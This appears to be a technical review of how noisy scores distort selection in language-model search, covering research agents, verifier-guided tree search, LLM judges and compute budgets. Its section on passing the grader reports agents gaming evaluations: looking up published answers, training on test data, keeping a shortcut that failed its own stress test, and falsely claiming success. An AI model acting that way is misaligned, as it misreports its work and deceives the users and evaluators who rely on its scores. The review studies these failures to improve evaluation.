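A search that submits its highest-scoring candidate tends to choose one with an inflated score. Each score combines the candidate's real quality with some error, so a candidate can rank first because of either. The more candidates the search compares, the larger the winner's error is likely to be. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid typically overestimates the item's value.

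Suppose an agent builds models for a prediction task and scores each one on 400 validation examples that it did not use for training. The models' true accuracies average 80%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. With only 400 examples, chance adds an error with a standard deviation of two points. If the errors are independent and everything follows a normal distribution, submitting the model with the best validation score gives these results on average:

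| Models tried | Best validation score | True accuracy of that model | True accuracy if a rare bug inflates some scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 83.4% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| 100 | 85.6% | 81.1% | 80.9% |
| 1,000 | 87.2% | 81.4% | 80.2% |

With 1,000 models, the best score is 7.2 points above the average, but only 1.4 points of that are real. The search is still worth running because this kind of random error slows improvement but doesn't reverse it.

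In the last column, one model in 500 has a bug that reports a perfect score whatever the model predicts, but is otherwise average. A search over ten models probably won't include one with the bug. A search over 1,000 models has an 86% chance of including at least one, and will then select it. The true accuracy of the selected model therefore rises at first and then falls as the search grows. More search does harm here because the largest scoring errors belong to models that are no better than the rest.

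Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on how selection changes the output, the expected true quality of a best-of-N choice changes direction at most once as N grows. It can rise and then fall, but it can also rise throughout, so a flawed score doesn't make large searches harmful in every case. As a precaution, a system can choose candidate i, with score rᵢ, with probability

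P(i) = e^(λrᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(λrⱼ)

A very large λ almost always selects the top-scoring candidate, while λ = 0 selects one at random. Tuning such settings reduced the harm in the experiments, but it requires some candidates whose true quality is known.

### Research agents that choose by validation score

Machine-learning research agents are a good test of this problem because they may try hundreds of models against the same validation data. MLE-bench measures them on past Kaggle competitions and awards a medal when an entry would have placed high enough on the leaderboard. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier work, choosing the final entry by test score instead of validation score would have raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points. Agents cannot choose this way because the test labels are secret, but the gap means that they had often found better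 entries than the ones they submitted.

Such a gap can have several causes. Noise can give a model a good score by luck, perhaps because a random split gave it easy validation examples. Overfitting occurs when repeated feedback adapts the model to peculiarities of those examples. Gaming occurs when the agent raises the score without improving the work, for instance by reporting a favourable number. A bug in the scoring code can have the same effect as gaming.

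AIRA2, a research agent from Meta, runs an evolutionary search with up to eight agents working in parallel. Hambardzumyan and colleagues gave it an evaluation procedure meant to deal with all these causes:

- The system splits the labelled data once, into 80% for training, 10% for search and 10% for the final choice. Every candidate faces the same split.
- The agents see the labels of the training portion only.
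- Separate software scores each candidate on the search portion and returns just the score. The agents' own reports don't count.
- The system chooses the final entry on the last 10%, which plays no part in the search.

They then removed this procedure and let the agents split the data and report their own scores, as earlier systems had done. The table gives the average leaderboard percentile over 30 competitions, with Gemini 3.0 Pro as the model.

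| | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the evaluation procedure | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Without it | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

The procedure added 15 points after one day of search and almost 20 after three. (The paper's text gives slightly smaller gains, 13.0 and 18.4.) The standard errors were around four points, so the benefit is clear. Without the procedure, two more days of search brought no improvement.

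Hambardzumyan and colleagues concluded that what earlier work had called overfitting was mostly noisy evaluation. To test this, they also chose final entries using the search portion, which the agents had been optimising against for up to three days. If the agents had overfitted those examples, the test results of these entries should have declined over time. The results kept improving, and choosing on the untouched portion was only marginally better.

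This is good evidence that overfitting to a fixed, hidden set was small, but weaker evidence that noise explains everything else, because removing the procedure changed several things at once. Agents without it had inconsistent splits, but they could also make mistakes in their scoring code or report misleading numbers. In one competition, an agent's code stored the correct answers as words but set the scoring function to expect numbers, so the function returned a perfect error of 0.0 for any predictions. A search guided by this score would have kept an unremarkable model as its best candidate indefinitely. The ablation can't separate the harm caused by such bugs from the harm caused by lucky splits.

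*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested for overfitting more directly. Agents based on Claude Opus developed models for eight datasets, from census records to language modelling, over up to several hundred rounds. The agents saw validation scores but not the validation examples. On all eight datasets, validation results stayed close to results on data outside the search.

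Bertran and colleagues then reduced the feedback to one bit per model, which told the agent whether the model had beaten the best so far. The resulting models did as well or slightly better on the unseen data. One-bit feedback also limits how much the agent can learn about individual validation examples. If the agent submits at most T models, the number of possible feedback histories up to the jth improvement is

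N_j = (T − 1)! / [ (j − 1)! (T − j)! ]

and the gap between the validation error and the true error of that model is, with high probability, at most

ε_j = √( ln(2N_j / δ_j) / 2n )

where n is the number of validation examples and δ_j is the accepted chance that the limit fails. With 50 submissions, 5,000 examples and 95% confidence overall, the limit is about 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh improvement. With 500 examples, it would be about three times as wide. All eight datasets had at least 5,000 validation examples, so agents working with much smaller sets may find much less reliable winners.

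The same agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise validation performance at all costs. In 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data, often because the agent had trained on the validation examples. For several tasks, the researchers had also shrunk the validation set or added wrong labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much the instruction alone mattered. It does show that these agents could overfit, and that withholding the examples prevents the most direct method, which is training on them.

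### Search guided by learned step scores

Tree search optimises against a score more heavily than a single final choice does, because it selects by that score at every step. Yu, Li and Wang (2025) measured the effect with two 7-billion-parameter models in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. Their beam search produced eight continuations of each path, kept the highest-scoring ones and repeated this until the solutions were complete. One trained scorer estimated whether a partial solution would reach the right answer, and another estimated whether its steps so far were correct. The table shows how much higher or lower the search's coverage was than that of the same number of independent solutions, for DeepSeekMath on the MATH dataset.

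| Scorer | Easiest problems, 1 path | Hardest problems, 1 path | Easiest problems, 32 paths | Hardest problems, 32 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates eventual success | +11.6 points | +7.0 | −3.1 | −23.9 |
| Judges the steps | +8.5 | +2.5 | −11.6 | −37.8 |

Guidance helped when the search followed one path but hurt when it followed 32, and it hurt more on hard problems than on easy ones. Yu and colleagues attributed 77% to 89% of the failed searches under the first scorer to selection errors, where the search had produced a partial solution that could still succeed but dropped it. The losses were even larger when the training data had no problems at the difficulty level of the test problems.

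The comparison uses coverage, which favours independent sampling because it counts correct answers that a system might not be able to identify. But the search also had an advantage, because it generated about eight times as many steps for the same number of finished solutions.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, derived a rough limit on how many candidates a noisy score can handle. Suppose one of n candidates is correct, its quality exceeds that of the others by Δ, and the scorer adds random error with standard deviation σ. Taking the highest of the wrong candidates' scores inflates it by about

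σ √( 2 ln(n − 1) )

The inflation exceeds the real difference once n passes

1 + e^(Δ² / 2σ²)

The limit is between two and three candidates if Δ equals σ, about eight if Δ is twice σ, and about 91 if Δ is three times σ, so a modest improvement in the scorer allows a much larger search. The formula tends to understate the limit because it assumes only one candidate is correct, whereas larger pools usually contain more correct candidates.

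Dalal and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 5,975 reasoning questions, comparing a trained step scorer with a self-score based on the probability each model assigned to its own text. With the self-score, widening the search from one path to four left Qwen2.5's accuracy unchanged and lowered Llama's by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9. With the trained scorer, the same change raised their accuracy by 3.4, 6.2 and 8.9 points, respectively. The trained scorer was clearly better over this range, but four paths is too few to reveal the later decline that Yu and colleagues found.

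Beam search can fail even when its value estimates are perfect. Rohatgi and colleagues constructed an example in which every partial output receives its exact expected value, yet beam search discards the start of the best output halfway through. The expected value is an average over all continuations, so it can be low even when one of them is excellent. To avoid discarding that start, beam search would need to keep a number of paths that grows exponentially with the length of the output.

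A less rigid use of step scores may help. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, let the model propose one step at a time and accept it with probability

w = (V · Q)^α

where V is the estimated chance that the step is correct, Q is the estimated chance that the solution will succeed from there, and α controls how strongly the scores count. With V = 0.9, Q = 0.5 and α = 1, the system accepts the step 45% of the time. If it rejects five proposals in a row, it picks one of them at random, favouring those with higher scores. It builds several solutions in this way and takes a majority vote, so one inflated score can't remove every alternative. Fadeeva and colleagues report higher average accuracy than with independent sampling or beam search, using models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters.

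A larger search can still improve results. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a language model scored partial answers to open-ended questions from 0 to 100, and results improved with the search budget in every setting, though the largest search still did worse than answering directly in some comparisons. That search compared only 20 continuations per step, so it may have been too small for the judge's rarer and larger errors to matter.

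### Scores that reward confident wording

When a language model scores an agent's transcript, the search also selects for whatever makes a transcript look successful. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judge models could tell real successes from runs in which the agent wrongly signalled success. On tau2-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark TauBench, no combination of judge and prompt exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, even when the judge had the full specification of the correct outcome.

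The judges also tended to rate honest admissions of failure below false claims of success. This preference doesn't lower the success rate, since both kinds of run had failed, but a search choosing between them would usually submit the one that misleads the user. Across three of the judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, assertive wording lowered the predicted chance of failure whether or not the run had succeeded.

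Wording can't be the whole problem, because GPT-4o reached an AUROC of only 0.54 on AppWorld, another agent benchmark, where agents signal completion through a database entry and write no closing message. It scored this low even with a checklist that included the rule that a run that only read data could not have completed a task that required changing it.

Judges of phone agents make a related mistake. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that they misclassified 9% to 24% of runs, and lists reliance on superficial matches with the expected screen among their systematic weaknesses. For software patches, *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) warns that models that judge code by reading it can respond to its style instead of its function. A search could exploit these biases, but these findings don't show how quickly the harm grows as the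 search gets larger.

### Passing the grader without doing the task

Tone doesn't affect an executable grader's score, but a candidate can still score well without doing the intended task. AIRA2 produced several examples on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 machine-learning research tasks. It beat the benchmark's recorded best published result on 11 tasks. Hambardzumyan and colleagues then read the solution code and found no problems in six of those 11.

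In the most serious of the other five cases, the agent looked up the published answers to a question-answering test and scored a perfect 1.0, when the best published result was 0.78. In another, it trained on data that included the test examples. The remaining three relied on existing models that had probably been trained on the benchmark or had already been trained on a very similar task, which makes the comparison unfair but is closer to ordinary model selection than to cheating. The agents ran in the same configuration as in the Kaggle experiments. Hiding labels inside the system offers little protection when the agent can find them on the internet.

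Sun and colleagues found a subtler case with Agent-as-a-Verifier, the system that runs its own checks on an agent's finished workspace. The Terminal-Bench task was to compute the largest eigenvalue of a small matrix, and a matching eigenvector, faster than a standard library does. The eigenvalue and eigenvector had to satisfy an equation given in the task. To save time, the agent added a shortcut for two-by-two matrices, but its results didn't satisfy the equation for some matrices whose entries differed greatly in size. The solution still received full marks because the benchmark's correctness tests used only one ordinary random matrix of each size, and its speed test never checked the answers. The verifier found a counterexample after trying 4,083 matrices.

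Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, though it may have been a numerical mistake made while optimising for speed. The agent had some warning, because its own later stress test reported a failure, but it kept the shortcut. If speed determines the score and the tests miss the fault, the search will favour the faulty version whether or not the agent intended the fault.

The hidden tests in SWE-bench can accept wrong patches in the same way. Running accepted patches against additional tests, as Stroebl and colleagues did for short programs, is one way to audit them. The audit has to be repeated as agents improve, because wrong programs from stronger models pass weak tests more often.

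### What a reviewer could notice

Repeating a check doesn't fix a gap in a test suite or a model's preference for confident wording, but the two flaws need different kinds of review. To get past a test, an agent has to change the program or interfere with the grader, and reviewers can inspect the evidence of either. An agent can raise a model's rating, however, just by describing the same work more confidently.

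A person who reads the code and the log could catch many of these failures. An error of exactly zero on a hard prediction task is suspicious, and a table of test answers is visible in the code. A reviewer could also have found the failed stress test in the log of the eigenvalue run. It is easy to check a final claim of success against the recorded actions.

Noise leaves no such trace, so a model that won because of an easy data split looks like any other, and only evaluation on fresh data will show that its score was too high. Reading the code may also miss a fault that appears only for unusual inputs. A system that generates counterexamples is more useful than a human reader for finding such faults.

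Fixed, external scoring has the strongest evidence for preventing overfitting, because AIRA2's ablation measured its effect on final results. Bertran and colleagues tested a way to detect overfitting after the fact. A language model summarised the winning strategy in at most 128 tokens, and a fresh agent tried to reproduce the result from only that summary and the training data. They treated a checkpoint as suspect if the fresh agent's model scored more than 5% worse on the validation data. This test flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and 6 of the 64 others.

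The overfitting in that experiment was deliberate and severe, so milder cases may be harder to detect. The check also works only if the fresh agent can't reach the validation data. If the winning strategy was to download the answers, a short summary would let another agent with internet access do the same.

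## How to divide a compute budget between attempts and checks

Every check uses compute that could have gone to another attempt. With coding agents, checking can take more tokens than making the attempts. *LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports both counts for DeepSWE-Preview, the 32-billion-parameter model behind the DeepSWE coding agent, on SWE-bench Verified. Sixteen attempts at an issue took about 850,000 tokens, and choosing one of them took about 1,050,000.

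The selection works much as it does in R2E-Gym. A trained verifier reads all 16 trajectories and drops the worse half before any tests run. In the detailed results, reading the trajectories took 827,000 tokens per issue (about 52,000 per trajectory), and writing new tests took 208,000.

These counts overstate how much compute checking used, because the verifier has 14 billion parameters, less than half as many as the agent. If compute per token is proportional to model size, and the test-writing model is as large as the agent, checking took about two thirds as much compute as solving.

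Verifiers that write out their reasoning use far more compute than those that only output a score. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, using problems from AIME 2025 and 32 answers per problem from a 32-billion-parameter model. A 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that read each finished solution and output one number added 2% to the compute. Heimdall, a verifier that writes a critique of each answer and is as large as the solver, used over 50% more compute than generating the answers did.

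### Filtering attempts with states the model has already computed

Han and colleagues replaced the verifier's first reading with a filter that needs no extra tokens. While an agent works, its model computes hidden states, the internal activations behind each token. LatentSift saves these and compares them with states from 1,383 successful and 1,383 failed training trajectories, all from other repositories. It works as follows:

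1. At each step t, average the final-layer states separately for the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and the environment's output.
2. For each of these three averages, find the distance to the nearest state from a failed trajectory and from a successful one. The margin is m_t = d_fail − d_success, so a positive margin means that the step looks more like past successes.
3. Combine the margins into q = Σ t·m_t / Σ t, which gives later steps more weight.
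4. Rank the 16 attempts by q for each kind of text, and take each attempt's lowest rank.
5. Average this with the attempt's rank from a small linear classifier trained on the same trajectories, and keep the best eight.

The tests then run on those eight patches, and the trained verifier reads only the trajectories that remain, about four per issue. Verification tokens fell 62.1%, from 1,035,000 to 392,000, while the success rate rose from 59.26% to 60.06%, a difference of four issues. With two other 32-billion-parameter agents, the filter cut verification tokens by about half, and the success rate rose by 1.2 percentage points for one and stayed the same for the other.

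Much of the saving comes from using the compute-intensive verifier last instead of first, which doesn't require access to the model's hidden states. Han and colleagues also tried keeping the eight attempts with the fewest steps. This gave 58.4% with DeepSWE-Preview. With the R2E-Gym agent it gave 47.6%, compared with 47.7% for LatentSift. They didn't test a workflow with no first filter, which would run the tests on all 16 patches. That would take more machine time but no extra test-writing tokens, because the system writes one set of tests per issue. LatentSift needs the hidden states, so it can't be used with agents built on most commercial models.

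### More answers or more checking

The cheap score in the AIME experiment was a poor selector by itself. Submitting the highest-scoring answer succeeded 60.8% of the time, compared with 66.6% for a majority vote. Montgomery and colleagues got 69.1% by combining the two. They gave each distinct answer a the score

score(a) = r̄ₐ − ½ · ln N / (nₐ + 1)

where r̄ₐ is the average verifier score of the solutions that end in a, nₐ is the number of those solutions, and N is the total number of solutions. With N = 32, the penalty is 0.87 for an answer that appears once and 0.16 for one that appears ten times, so a single overrated solution rarely wins.

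Written critiques can be more accurate, but the same compute could generate more answers to vote on. Montgomery and colleagues report that Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When to Solve, When to Verify*, found that such verifiers needed up to eight times as much compute to match a majority vote and gained little even with 128 times as much. In the AIME experiment, written critiques overtook the combined method only above 2.2 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per problem, slightly more than it takes to generate 32 answers. At that point further answers added little, so closer checking became the better use of compute.

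Singhi and colleagues also estimated that, to make the best use of a compute budget C, the number of solutions should grow as C^0.57 and the number of checks per solution as C^0.39. Ten times the budget would then mean about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

### Planning from a small labelled sample

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* tests whether any such rule works everywhere. Iyengar's alternative, SPLIT, first runs a pilot on tasks with known answers, typically with 32 attempts per task. From the results, it estimates how solve rates vary between tasks, how often the verifier errs, and how often different models fail on the same tasks. It then uses the success formula for imperfect verifiers to predict the result of every combination of models, attempts and checks that fits the budget, and picks the best.

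Iyengar used half of the tasks in each dataset for planning and measured success on the other half. The table shows how many percentage points each rule fell short of the best choice in hindsight, averaged over a range of budgets. Each rule appears in a setting where it did badly.

| Fixed rule | Setting | Loss with the rule | Loss with SPLIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the strongest model | MATH, simulated verifier | 12.4 | 0.5 |
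| Use the model with the most accuracy per unit of cost | MATH, simulated verifier | 19.8 | 0.5 |
| Divide attempts evenly among models | MATH, simulated verifier | 16.7 | 0.5 |
| Singhi and colleagues' exponents | MATH, simulated verifier | 12.0 | 0.5 |
| One judge call per answer | GPQA, model judges | 2.6 | 0.02 |
| Nine judge calls per answer | GPQA, model judges | 3.8 | 0.02 |
| Accept patches that score above 0.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 2.6 | 0.3 |
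| Submit a random patch | SWE-bench Verified | 3.6 | 0.3 |

Every fixed rule lost 2.5 points or more in at least one case, but the largest losses exaggerate the problem because anyone setting a budget by hand would notice their cause. At the smallest budgets on MATH, a single attempt by the strongest model, Llama-3-70B, needed more compute than the whole budget. The rules that required this model therefore submitted no answers, while SPLIT made three attempts with the 8-billion-parameter version and reached 36%.

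The same problem accounts for most of the loss from Singhi and colleagues' exponents, which they fitted for a single solver and a verifier that writes critiques. When the question was how many judge calls to make per answer, which is closer to the question they studied, the exponents lost only 0.05 points on MATH-500 and 1.2 on GPQA. The experiments therefore don't refute the advice to increase attempts faster than checks. On CodeContests with real tests, SPLIT scored only 0.3 points higher than always using the strongest model, a difference that could be chance.

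SPLIT can plan well even when its forecasts are poor, because it only has to rank the options. On MATH, its largest forecasting error averaged 11 points, but most of the error affected all options alike. It does need a good description of the verifier. On SWE-bench Verified, a version that assumed the same verifier error rates for every issue lost 2.4 points, almost as much as the fixed threshold did.

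The pilot also prevents allocating too much compute to using different models. If Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B failed independently on MATH, dividing the attempts between them would add about 5 points. They mostly fail on the same problems, so the actual gain was 1.6 points, compared with the 2.4 points SPLIT predicted.

### Why more attempts call for a stricter check

In the SWE-bench experiment, Iyengar used patches from the R2E-Gym agent and scores from its trained verifier. When the agent submitted a single patch without checking it, it succeeded 32.5% of the time. Submitting the patch only if it scored above 0.5 lowered the success rate to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct patches and the agent had no other attempt to submit.

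More attempts make up for correct patches that the check rejects, but not for wrong patches that it accepts, so a stricter check becomes more useful as the number of attempts grows. In an invented example, each attempt has a 30% chance of producing a correct patch. A lenient check accepts 90% of correct patches and 40% of wrong ones, while a strict check accepts 50% of correct patches and 5% of wrong ones. The agent submits one of the accepted patches, chosen at random.

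| Attempts | No check | Lenient check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 15% |
| 2 | 30% | 39% | 27% |
| 4 | 30% | 47% | 45% |
| 8 | 30% | 49% | 65% |
| 16 | 30% | 49% | 78% |

SPLIT followed the same pattern, using no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

A simpler option is to submit the highest-scoring patch, whatever its score. This beat all three thresholds that Iyengar tested on these patches, by at least 4.4 points with 16 attempts. A threshold is still useful when a wrong patch does more harm than no patch, or as a signal to stop.

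Stopping early frees compute for other tasks. On CodeContests, Iyengar simulated agents that stopped at the first program to pass the public tests. They solved about as many problems as agents on the fixed plan and used 5% to 25% less of the budget. Using the saved compute on unsolved problems, and choosing each next attempt from the results so far, raised success by an average of 0.56 points. The gain was small partly because no model could solve most of the problems.

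### Moving compute between branches as the budget shrinks

An agent can also redirect compute while it works on a single task. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, introduced a rule for agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia, with fixed limits on searches and output tokens. After each step, the agent's own model estimates how much the step has helped, and the system raises or lowers the branch's value V, which lies between 0.1 and 1. It then picks branch i to extend with probability

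P(i) = Vᵢ^(1/r) / Σⱼ Vⱼ^(1/r)

where r is the share of the budget that remains, using whichever of the two limits is closer to running out. The exponent is 1 at the start and 5 when a fifth of the budget is left.

Suppose an agent may make 20 searches, has plenty of tokens, and has four branches, A to D, with values of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. With the whole budget left, the weights equal the values and add up to 2, so A's chance of being chosen is 0.8 / 2, or 40%. With four searches left, each value is raised to the fifth power, which gives weights of 0.328, 0.078, 0.010 and 0.0003. These add up to 0.416, so A's chance rises to 79%.

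| Branch | Value | Chance of the next search, 20 left | Chance of the next search, 4 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 40% | 79% |
| B | 0.6 | 30% | 19% |
| C | 0.4 | 20% | 2% |
| D | 0.2 | 10% | under 0.1% |

The exponent rises with each search. If the values stayed the same and no new branches appeared, A would get on average 1.6 of the first four searches and 3.6 of the last four.

Li and colleagues compared this method with a majority vote over independent attempts on four sets of questions that need several facts to answer. With five searches per question, GPT-OSS-20B matched the reference answer 33.8% of the time using this method and 19.4% using the majority vote. The vote needed 20 searches to reach 33.4%. Qwen3-30B reached 38.6% with five searches using this method, while majority voting with the same model never exceeded about 29%.

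They then removed parts of the system, using GPT-OSS-20B with ten searches:

| Method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Majority vote over independent attempts | 26.8% |
| Tree, next branch chosen at random | 21.5% |
| Tree guided by values, without the changing exponent | 30.9% |
| Full method | 38.8% |

Random branching did worse than independent attempts, so the benefit came from the guidance, not the tree. However, the values both choose branches and determine whether the system prompts the agent to answer, go deeper or try something different, so the experiment doesn't isolate their effect on branch selection. A separate rule forces the agent to answer before the budget runs out, whereas the vote counts only finished attempts. This difference may explain part of the large gap at five searches.

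For these agents, checking costs much less than acting. At the prices Li and colleagues used, one search cost half a cent, while all the model's tokens for a five-search question cost about a tenth of a cent. Self-evaluation that prevents a single wasted search therefore saves several times what it costs.

Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026), in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, adapted Monte Carlo tree search in a similar way. If ρ is the share of the token budget left, they multiply the exploration bonus by ρ and add

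(1 − ρ) · d / d̂

to the value of each unfinished branch, where d is its depth and d̂ is the typical depth at which answers are complete. The search therefore starts wide and increasingly favours branches that are close to finishing. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, Qwen3-32B averaged 79.8% over three budgets, compared with 75.8% for ordinary Monte Carlo tree search and 76.5% for independent attempts. The budgets leave out the cost of the 7-billion-parameter reward model, which had to score every step of the tree but only the finished answers of the independent attempts.

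A fixed limit on width can serve the same purpose. *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Width-Limited Tree Search, which allows at most W branches at each depth of the tree. Once a depth is full, the search can extend only branches at that depth or deeper, so it can't spend the whole budget on first steps. With Qwen3-14B as both solver and verifier, average accuracy on four reasoning and programming benchmarks was 45.7%, compared with 38.8% for best-of-N and 41.2% for ordinary Monte Carlo tree search. The width-limited search used 18% fewer tokens than best-of-N, but that figure also excludes the verifier, so the saving in total compute is unclear.

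### Fewer continuations where branches agree

The rules so far use values to decide both which branches to extend and how much compute to give them. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) separate the two decisions in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*. They found that continuations from the same partial solution were often near-duplicates, and that the similarity of sibling steps predicted the similarity of what followed. A search can therefore estimate how much variety a branch offers before exploring it.

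They measure disagreement among n sibling steps as

U = [2 / (n(n − 1))] · Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)), summed over all pairs i < j

where eᵢ is the model's hidden state at the last token of step i and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for states that point in the same direction. The system rescales U across the current steps and compares it with a threshold. If the siblings disagree, it keeps all of them and the full number of continuations. If they agree, it keeps only the two with the highest values and halves the number of continuations from each.

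In the earlier example with branches A to D, each branch normally gets four continuations. If the branches contain different ideas, the search generates all 16 continuations. If they are paraphrases of one another, it extends only A and B, twice each, and generates four.

Huang and colleagues tested this with two models, two sources of values, two search methods and three sets of mathematics problems. Token use fell in all 24 combinations, by 10% to 90%. Accuracy rose in ten, fell in ten and stayed the same in four. With Llama-3.1-8B and a trained step scorer, accuracy with beam search fell by 1.3 to 2.2 points on each set.

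The 90% saving was measured against an unusually wasteful baseline. Monte Carlo tree search with Qwen3-32B used 134,000 tokens per MATH-500 problem. The new rule reduced this to 14,000, while accuracy went from 88% to 89%. Ordinary beam search reached 86.7% with 10,000 tokens. The rule also saved tokens on Blocksworld and on a set of yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose, but none of these tests involved an agent using tools.

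### Which rules tolerate poor scores

An early filter can be inaccurate if better checks follow it. With DeepSWE-Preview, keeping a random eight of the 16 attempts, as a filter with useless scores would, preserved at least one correct patch on 93.2% of the issues that had one. LatentSift preserved one on 97.7% of those issues, and the trained verifier on 97.4%.

Li and colleagues' selection rule is much more sensitive to scoring errors, especially near the end of the budget. If A's high value is a mistake, most of the last searches go to a dead end. The size of the scores matters as well as their order. Suppose an overconfident model rates the same four branches at 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75. With four searches left, A's chance of being selected is then 37% instead of 79%, so the agent keeps exploring when it should be finishing. To limit inflated scores, Li and colleagues ask the model how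 much the latest step helped instead of how good the branch is.

Miyamoto and colleagues' search depends less on fine distinctions between scores, because the remaining budget and the depth of each branch also guide it. Their reward model gave mostly scores close to its minimum or maximum. The search could use these scores to discard clearly bad branches but not to rank the good ones, and it still beat the competing methods in most settings. In the width-limited search, an early scoring error can be permanent, because the agent can't return to a shallow branch once a deeper level is full.

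Huang and colleagues' rule sets the number of continuations based only on how similar the branches are, so inaccurate values don't affect that number. But similar branches may all contain the same mistake, in which case the rule reduces exploration when a different approach is needed.

SPLIT can work with a bad verifier as long as the pilot measures the verifier's errors correctly, since it can use the verifier less or not at all. An outdated pilot is a bigger problem. When Iyengar used a small pilot of the oldest systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified to predict the coverage of later ones, every forecasting method's predictions were far too low.
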